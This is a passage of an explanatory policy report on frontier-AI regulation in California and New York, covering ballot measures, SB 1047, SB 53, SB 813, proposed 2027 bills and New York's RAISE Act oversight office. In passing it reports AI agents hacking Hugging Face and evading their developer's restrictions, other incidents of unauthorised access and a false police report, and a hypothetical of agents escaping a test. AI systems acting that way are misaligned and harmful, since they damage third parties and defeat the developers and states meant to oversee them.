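California can also enforce some promises without a special regulator. The California Department of Justice is suing OpenAI partly over its public assurances that experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight. But the state sued four months after the attack, while the commission could have asked about the oversight before testing began.

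### Does corporate form have anything to do with risk?

A model's ability to break into a computer network does not depend on its developer's charter. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together on this assumption in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) makes the same claim against all of them, although only Anthropic and OpenAI have public benefit corporations. Under Oldham's measure, Google could have trained a more capable model than Anthropic or OpenAI without the commission's approval. If the commission had restricted OpenAI, customers and researchers might have moved to a competitor that had made no public benefit commitment.

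Oldham answered this well by filing two measures. The AI Safety Commission would have covered companies of any corporate form, and the Public Benefit Commission would have added oversight for those that had made a further promise. Such added oversight is not unusual. A bank that also manages pension funds answers to more than one regulator because it has more than one kind of duty.

If both measures had taken effect, though, the promise would have been expensive. If OpenAI and Google each had $5 billion in California revenue, Google would have paid $20 million a year to one commission, while OpenAI would have paid between $70 million and $120 million a year to two. Even if certification had allowed OpenAI to start an expansion 14 days after notifying the first commission, it would still have had to wait for the second.

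Some evidence also suggests that the measure would have covered the right companies, at least in 2026. The complaint opens with four incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face: an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote count data. The news reports it cites attribute the first two to OpenAI's systems and the last two to Anthropic's. But four incidents are few, and these two companies may have investigated or disclosed more than other developers. A rule based on corporate form would also fail once the most dangerous model came from a developer without that form.

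The answer therefore justifies only part of the measure. It makes sense to ask a public benefit corporation for a public benefit plan even if Google does not have to provide one. Requiring approval for capability expansions is harder to defend on this basis, because its main purpose is to prevent harm, and the harm a model does to people is the same whatever its developer's charter promised.

### Could a company just drop the status?

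A Delaware public benefit corporation can usually become an ordinary one with the approval of its board and a majority of the voting shares. A developer facing this measure could therefore have weighed conversion against an annual bill of perhaps $50 million to $100 million, a licence for every major advance and the risk of prison for its executives. Converting would have lost the company some goodwill, but xAI gave up its public benefit status by May 2024 and hardly anyone noticed for more than a year.

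OpenAI would have found it harder than Anthropic to end its coverage under the measure. Its agreement with California requires the nonprofit's consent and 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the company changes its mission or who controls it. The measure also covered nonprofits, so OpenAI might have remained covered even after its business became an ordinary corporation. That would depend on whether the Foundation's control of the company was enough to bring it under the measure, which the official accounts leave unclear. Anthropic has no such agreement and no nonprofit parent with charitable assets, so its stockholders and directors could have ended its coverage more easily.

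The commission might have been able to stop a company from leaving its oversight by changing legal status. Its authority over corporate governance and material transactions could have covered such a change, depending on how the text defined those terms. The Attorney General also described the regulated companies as ones that "were incorporated as" public benefit corporations or nonprofits. The past tense could mean that a company founded in one of those forms stays covered even after changing its status.

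That reading would keep existing companies from leaving the commission's jurisdiction, but it would also discourage new ones from entering it. Founders would know that one line in a charter would subject them to the commission permanently and that omitting it had no downside, so most would leave it out. Fewer companies would then make the promises the law was meant to enforce. Ramarao's measure is less exposed to this problem. According to the California Attorney General's summary, it applies to for-profit companies that receive charitable assets, and a company cannot change where its assets came from. Future founders could still avoid that measure by never starting a charity, but those who wanted donations would have to accept it.

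### Incorporated "under California law"

Read literally, the official summary covers none of the leading developers, which could have left the measure with no companies to regulate. It describes the regulated companies as public benefit corporations or nonprofits incorporated "under California law", but OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. In California, a "public benefit corporation" is a type of nonprofit, so the phrase covers groups such as food banks and theatre companies, which the threshold for spending on computation would then exclude.

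The table shows how much depends on the reading, assuming that each developer meets the measure's other thresholds.

| Developer | Current form | If present status in any state counts | If past status also counts | If only California incorporation counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation under a Delaware nonprofit | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
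| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Ordinary corporation; xAI was once a Nevada benefit corporation | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| Google and Meta | Ordinary corporations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrow reading is probably wrong. A petition summary is only a description, and courts start from the text of the law. The Legislative Analyst lists the conditions as spending on computation, a connection to California, and public benefit or nonprofit status, and does not mention the state of incorporation. A separate test for a connection to California would also add little if every covered company had to be incorporated there. Oldham plainly had OpenAI in mind, and is unlikely to have written a felony statute for AI companies that applied to no AI company.

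Still, courts look at ballot materials when the text of an initiative is ambiguous, because these show what voters thought they were approving. OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed out that everyone who signed the petition had read that the measure was about companies incorporated under California law. Oldham could have avoided this argument by writing the measure to cover companies with a public benefit purpose under any state's law.

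The broad reading also raises a conflict with Delaware law, which governs how directors of a Delaware company weigh profit against its public benefit and gives them wide discretion. A California commission that told directors how to weigh the two would be overriding that law. Its legal authority would be stronger if it regulated what the company does in California, such as training or selling a model. But that authority would come from the company's activity, so it would apply equally to a company that has made no public benefit commitment.

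### The end of Oldham's two measures

California cleared both measures for signature gathering on February 4, 2026. Petition drives in the state typically cost millions of dollars. Oldham, who had worked for a family boat-chartering business, had no campaign organisation. He told Politico that he had never intended to run a serious campaign and only wanted to raise awareness.

People in the field saw the proposals and asked who Oldham was, and many advocates were sceptical of such far-reaching ideas from an unknown author. OpenAI, which was sponsoring its own initiative, looked into his background and found that a relative of his was a senior employee at Anthropic. Another relative was friends with, and had invested with, Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI.

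The New York Post reported that OpenAI then asked California's Fair Political Practices Commission to investigate Oldham's connections. OpenAI also questioned whether he had ties to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which sponsored Ramarao's measure, filed the same day as his. Oldham said he had never heard of the coalition. He acknowledged the other connections but played them down, saying he had met Ravine a few times ten years earlier and had not been close to the relative at Anthropic for about 20 years. He called her job there "pure coincidence".

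Anthropic said that it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them. It also objected to what it called an apparent "personal attack on one of our employees". Measure 25-0033 gives some support to Anthropic's denial. On the most likely reading, the new commission would have covered only two leading developers, including Anthropic, and would not have covered Google or Meta. A company that wanted to burden OpenAI would have had little reason to burden itself in the same way. This does not rule out a hidden backer, but nobody has published evidence of one.

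Oldham said he withdrew the measures "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", and he told Politico, "I was naive." Apart from OpenAI's research into his background, the only specific step by the company that SFist describes is its complaint to the commission. Filing a complaint is lawful, and OpenAI was entitled to ask who was behind two proposed laws that could have stopped its work. But a complaint from one of the world's most valuable companies could still frighten a man with no lawyers or colleagues.

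SFist dates the withdrawal to Tuesday, February 24, but the state's notices are dated Thursday, February 26, as is the withdrawal in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. Hackeling (2026) informed county officials about 25-0033 in *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence* and about the safety measure in *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*. Both measures had been in circulation for 22 days. Oldham never ran a real petition drive, so their failure isn't evidence of what Californians thought of either commission.

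No outcome of OpenAI's complaint against Oldham is publicly known. The Fair Political Practices Commission enforces a law that requires political committees to disclose the money they receive and spend. Having a relative at a rival company does not break that law, so OpenAI would probably have needed evidence that someone had secretly paid for the measures. Withdrawing the measures would not necessarily have ended the case. In an unrelated case, Burton (2025), an enforcement official at the commission, noted that the law's definition of a measure includes initiatives that never qualify for the ballot.

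The California Fair Political Practices Commission's general figures show that it often rejects complaints. Its *Executive Staff Report* (2026) for January and February counts 182 new cases and 143 rejected complaints and referrals. In March and April, staff opened 152 cases and rejected 219 complaints and referrals, according to the commission's *Executive Staff Reports* (2026). Cases can stay open for years. At the end of March 2026, staff still had 120 cases from 2023 and 242 from 2024.

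## How California's legislature moved from a frontier model agency to a disclosure law

California's legislature considered a state agency for frontier AI in 2024, more than a year before anyone filed the ballot measures. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, but the legislature removed the Division before passing the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed the amended version. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to approve their models.

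### What the Frontier Model Division would have done

The California Legislature's June 2024 draft placed the Division in the state's Department of Technology. The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It aimed to prevent "hazardous capabilities", such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or to cause $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure.

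Developers would have judged their own models, and could have exempted themselves from most of the duties by giving reasonable assurance that a planned model would not come close to a hazardous capability. They would have had to send the Division their reasons in a certification under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake would not have been in violation if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

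A developer without an exemption had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and send the Division a written safety protocol. It could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Each year, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance, describe the model's hazardous capabilities, and assess the risk that the protocol would fail.

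The Division could not have refused a certification or stopped a training run. Developers would have had up to 30 days after releasing a new model to file the certification reporting its test results. The Division would have reviewed certifications annually, published a summary and advised the attorney general on possible violations. Only a court could have ordered a shutdown, and it could have ordered the model's deletion only after actual harm or theft, or in response to an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model trained with $200 million of compute.

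The Division's guidance could have given it more control than its formal powers suggest. The draft required developers to implement all "covered guidance" before training, including the Division's own standards. If the Division had issued a standard that no one should train a larger model until an outside laboratory had tested the previous one, a company that skipped the test and trained anyway would have broken the law. The laboratory would have held something close to a veto. A court might have found that such a standard went too far, but the draft left considerable room for it.

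Under the draft, the Division would also have described the kinds of AI incident likely to justify a state of emergency, and a committee would have advised the governor on when to proclaim one. Any resulting order would have come from the governor. Developers would have paid for the Division through fees, including one for each certification, but the total could not have exceeded the reasonable cost of running it.

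### Why the Division disappeared

Few people argued about the Division separately from the rest of the bill. The bill's sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice, supported the agency as part of the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the whole bill. Eight California members of Congress also intervened against it, a move that *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual.

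In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the Division and focus on holding developers responsible for harm rather than policing their precautions beforehand. The company worried that detailed rules would lock in poor methods while safety research was still young. This concern was reasonable because the agency's guidance would have been binding, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which the agency would have supervised.

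The August amendments removed the Division. Under the version the legislature passed at the end of that month, developers would have sent their statements of compliance and incident reports to the attorney general. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The ban on taking an unreasonable risk no longer applied to training, only to releasing a model or using it for anything besides training and evaluation.

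A new Board of Frontier Models would have taken over a small part of the Division's work. The governor would have chosen five of its nine members and legislative leaders the other four. Another state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have issued regulations each year updating the definition of a covered model, and the Board's main power would have been to approve those regulations before they took effect. The Board could thus have changed which companies the law covered, but it would have had no power over what they built.

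Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He didn't reject state regulation in principle or single out the Board for criticism.

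SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also uses the 10^26 threshold, and it places its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue. Like SB 1047, it would not cover a small, cheap and dangerous model. His objection makes more sense as an argument about how much the law should require, because covering the wrong models does less damage if the law requires only disclosure.

### From the working group to SB 53

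After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI researchers and policy experts, who published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. The report did not argue for or against any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and tests, that outsiders be able to check those claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the government collect reports of serious incidents. It also warned against using compute alone to decide which companies to regulate.

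In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws will need. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, as long as the law requires the right information and lawmakers have time to act on it.

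Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the group's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the new requirements as an application of the group's "trust, but verify" approach, though the final law relies more on trust than on verification. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill and that it lost safety and liability provisions before passage. Anthropic endorsed the final version, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that the requirements largely matched what the company was already doing.

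### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings estimates that between five and eight companies meet both tests.

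Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it secures unreleased models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

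The law doesn't dictate what a company must commit to in its framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that can plan a biological attack. If a new model fails a test for that ability, the company can amend the framework, release the model, and publish the change with a justification up to 30 days later. It would have to disclose the failed test in the report that accompanies the release, which would draw public criticism, but it wouldn't need anyone's consent.

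The law requires a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new model. The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in it and say how far outside evaluators took part. In addition, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

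Developers must tell the same office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The disclosure law gives employees special protection from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for this narrow definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a grave danger that breaks no law would probably have neither protection. SB 1047 would have covered employees more broadly, and its June draft included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities.

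Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue must still publish a basic transparency report and disclose incidents, though the law sets no penalty for failing to do so. California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices, might fill this gap.

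| | SB 1047, June 2024 draft | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the company's documents | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general | The public, with some reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Main safety duty | Do not train or release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Do not release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it |
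| Outside audit | Optional certification | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| State power to refuse a model | None | None | None |

The last row is the same throughout because none of these bills included an approval power over models. Between 2024 and 2025, the legislature dropped the legal duty to avoid unreasonable risks, along with a specialised body that could have made that duty more demanding over time. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

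### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the public has little information about how it has worked. Companies publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, but the first isn't due until January 1, 2027, so there is no official count of incidents yet.

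The most serious known incident apparently fell outside the law. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The statute recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
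- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The attack injured no one and is not known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. Deception is the closest fit, because the agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions. But the law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and the state would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) is more cautious than the state's answer, stating that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold. The public learned about most of these incidents because companies chose to disclose them.

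Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to prefer the narrower law. SB 1047 as passed would have given the state a better claim to a report, since it covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A report within 72 hours would also have come after the attack, so it would have helped the state respond to it but not prevent it.

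California is not known to have collected a penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Bonta's November lawsuit relies on nuisance and consumer law rather than SB 53, although the penalty he seeks for each violation is far below SB 53's maximum. SB 53 does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. But an allegation about how carefully OpenAI ran its tests may be easier to prove under consumer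 law, which doesn't require a link to a catastrophe.

Critics had expected enforcement to be difficult. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

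OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity. One expert suggested that this could also burden competitors less able to afford the safeguards. Improving safety and burdening competitors are both plausible motives, and the proposal addresses a real gap either way. OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had better security. SB 53 gave the state no power to order that pause or to decide when it should end.

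### SB 813 and private certifiers

The legislature left the reporting gap open in its 2026 session but passed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which lets the state designate private organisations to review AI systems. The idea had appeared in the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, which would have let the Division accredit outside certifiers for three years at a time.

McNerney's original 2025 version offered developers much more, because a certificate from one of these bodies would have given them a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters hoped this would encourage companies to adopt high standards without the state having to write them. Opponents saw it as legal immunity that a company could buy from a private regulator. The certifiers would have depended on developers for business, so a strict one could have lost its clients to a lenient one. People harmed by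 a developer that should not have been certified would then have found it harder to win compensation, despite having no say in who certified it.

The bill did not pass in 2025. Newsom signed a revised version in September 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) describes it as a framework for certifying "independent verification organizations" that review AI models for safety risks and recommend improvements. Developers don't have to use these organizations. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues.

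This is a much weaker benefit than the original defence. If hackers used a model to shut down a hospital and a patient sued the developer, the developer could show the court a favourable audit. The patient could reply that the auditor had missed an obvious danger, and the court would weigh both. An audit could even hurt a developer that had ignored the auditor's recommendations. Companies that expect a bad result therefore have a reason not to ask for an audit, though their audits would be the most useful.

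The state must set its criteria for designating the organisations by May 1, 2027. A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet independence standards starting in 2029. Neither law lets an auditor stop a release. Registration should help reduce lenient auditing, but the new organisations may operate for about two years before it is required.

### Bills for 2027

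Newsom's September executive order also told state agencies to consider mandatory verification, auditors inside the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The agencies' November recommendations included the emergency shutdown power. Legislators introduced several bills on December 7, 2026.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would move SB 53 closer to supervision. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers, and developers would have to report incidents like those of the past summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, a definition that would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue. Mowshowitz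 (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

AB 1 does not appear to require the state's approval before a release. In Bauer-Kahan's summary, the developer carries out the risk assessment and no official signs off on it. The Office of Emergency Services could, however, issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. If an evaluator working for a developer noticed that agents had escaped from a test and alerted the office the same day, the state could intervene instead of reading about the incident in a company blog post weeks later. But if a model looked dangerous and no incident had occurred, the office might have to wait for one before issuing an order.

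Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 comes closer to an approval power. Besides delaying the use of new models in AI research, it would limit the share of computing power that developers use for such research and set a minimum for spending on safety. Mowshowitz also describes possible limits on how fast, or how far, capabilities may advance, which the government would set over time. A developer that reached a limit could not continue until officials raised it. This would resemble refusing a licence, except that one decision could hold back every developer at once, and no company could get ahead by making a better case for its own model.

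Mowshowitz supports both bills but admits that he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, because he feared the state would apply it badly. That risk remains. If the state sets the cap on research computing too low, it could stop useful research throughout the industry, and if it measures the wrong thing, companies will find ways to advance without reaching the cap. Even some people who favour tighter rules have doubts about it. A separate bill, SB 11, would avoid these judgements by imposing an outright moratorium.

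The California Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, is now asking for stronger powers by formally co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign or veto the bills. Moses notes that California laws ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in 2028, unless two-thirds of the legislature voted for an earlier date.

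## New York's oversight office and bills in other states

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous frontier models, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed a similar ban in California's SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law, the RAISE Act, only after legislators agreed to replace the ban with disclosure rules. In return, they got a specialised office to supervise frontier developers. California has no such office. New York's office cannot block a model. A separate New York bill would let a state official do so by requiring licences, but it has never left committee.

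### The ban on dangerous releases

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) that passed covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. It had no revenue test, so it would have covered a start-up funded entirely by investors. It barred these companies from deploying any model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

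Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to develop or test that model. A developer that kept a model private but used it to run the company's accounts would have deployed it. Using the model to design its successor might also have counted as deployment, because the exception covered developing "the frontier model" and did not mention other models.

Developers would have judged the risk themselves. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could have asked a judge to stop the deployment. This differs from an approval power because a developer could have deployed its model unless the state went to court and won.

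The state might also have learned of a dangerous model too late. Developers had to send the attorney general a redacted safety protocol before deployment, but they only had to keep their test results on file, not submit them, and they did not have to announce a release date. If a company's tests had shown that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the attorney general would probably have needed a tip from an employee to act before release. An earlier New York Senate draft would have helped by requiring annual independent audits and protecting employees who warned of a substantial risk, even if their employer had broken no law. The legislature dropped both provisions before passing the bill.

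A court could hardly decide whether a risk was unreasonable without looking at the company's precautions, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) went too far in describing the ban as strict liability, which normally applies however careful a company has been. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* also went too far in objecting that the ban gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. The attorney general would have chosen whom to sue, but a judge would have made the final decision about whether the risk was unreasonable.

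The standard was vague, as critics said. It included no tests or thresholds, so a developer could not be sure in advance whether a release was lawful. A cautious developer might have consulted the attorney general's office before a risky launch, which would have given that office some of the influence of a licensing body.

### What the amendments removed and added

Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators negotiated to restore some of their provisions. She signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that they would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026.

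| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Dangerous releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| A company's own use of a model | Usually counts as deployment | Does not count as deployment |
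| What the attorney general can seek under the Act | Penalties and court orders | Penalties |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The change in coverage matters most for developers with large investments but low revenue. City & State New York points out that the original test would also have covered Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenue.

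The attorney general can still seek court orders under other laws, such as Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers businesses that repeatedly act illegally. But releasing a dangerous model no longer violates the RAISE Act, so the state would need to find another violation, such as a company repeatedly ignoring its own framework.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days. New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident, however. California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet its reporting threshold, so New York would probably not have received a report either. The June 2025 version of New York's bill would have given the state a stronger case for requiring a report, because it covered failures of a company's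 technical controls and models acting on their own, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, though law firms have published different dates. The New York State Senate (2026) amendments substituted this date for the original clause, under which the Act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027, which appears in neither the original nor the amended text. The Act requires no audits, but Kilpatrick lists annual audits among its requirements, apparently because the firm relied on the earlier draft that contained them.

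The original 90 days ended on March 19, 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendments. On a literal reading, New York's ban on dangerous releases was in force for about a week, but nobody is known to have used it.

### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The new office is part of the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers and licenses virtual currency businesses. The head of the office reports to the superintendent of financial services. Unlike the California ballot measures, the RAISE Act does not provide for appointed commissioners, fixed terms or special conflict-of-interest rules, so the office has no formal independence from the rest of the department.

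A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded one must list owners of at least 50 percent. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner.

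This is a registration requirement, even though developers must meet it to operate. The Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete and accurate statement. If a developer filed one and paid its share, the office could not bar it from operating in New York, even if the developer's latest model looked dangerous.

A company that does not file owes $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that must register. The attorney general could argue that a missing statement also violates the general duty to transmit required documents, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

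Developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives no formula or maximum. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $2 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, Google would pay far more than Anthropic. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents this funding as an advantage over California's law. The arrangement should protect the office from some budget cuts, but a few companies would bear the whole cost and would have a reason to object whenever the office hired more staff.

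Developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule. Members of the public can report incidents to the New York office too. Its first annual report is due on January 1, 2028.

The most important power of New York's office is to write rules. It may adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the Act, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the Act demands. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the agency in charge of California's law has no comparable authority. The Act sets no deadline for these rules, so the office can begin work with only the text of the statute.

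In September, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that New York's AI oversight office had its first full-time employee. The next day, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that registration would begin in November. The office opened its online portal on November 10 and gave developers until January 1 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

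The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT can impose the daily fines itself, but only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties.

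### How the office could gain influence

DIGIT could use its rules to learn about a model before the public does. If it required developers to submit their risk assessments 30 days before a release, and one assessment showed that a model had failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, DIGIT could not order a delay, but it could question the company and inform the attorney general. The company would then know that the state already had evidence for a later lawsuit. Some companies would probably wait and fix the problem, though one in a close race with a rival might release the model anyway.

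The department can also influence developers through its authority over banks and insurers. It has told these firms that the launch of a powerful new AI model can be a reason to update their cybersecurity risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. If it also told banks what safety evidence to request before buying access to a model, developers who wanted banks as customers would have to provide that evidence. This would put no pressure on a company that used its most dangerous model only for its own research.

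Hochul has said that the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler. DIGIT would have trouble imposing one by itself, because the Act requires companies to describe and follow their own safety measures and does not let the state choose them. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could make the same argument against a compulsory kill switch, and the argument would be much stronger if DIGIT claimed the right to approve models.

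The legislature could create an approval power with a short amendment. The Act already bans operating in New York without a statement "filed with the office". If legislators changed "filed with" to "approved by", registration would become a licence. They would also need to add grounds for refusal and a deadline for decisions, and to raise the penalty, since a developer could easily afford to pay $1,000 a day and ignore a refusal. The licence would apply to the company unless legislators required a new statement for each model.

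DIGIT would also need many more experts. An office that had just hired its first full-time employee could receive registrations but could not judge whether a new model from OpenAI or Google was safe.

### The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act

Assembly Member Clyde Vanel introduced A8195, the New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023), on October 27, 2023. The bill would require a licence to operate any "high-risk" AI system in the state, including systems that make medical diagnoses, score credit, drive vehicles, target advertising or control critical infrastructure.

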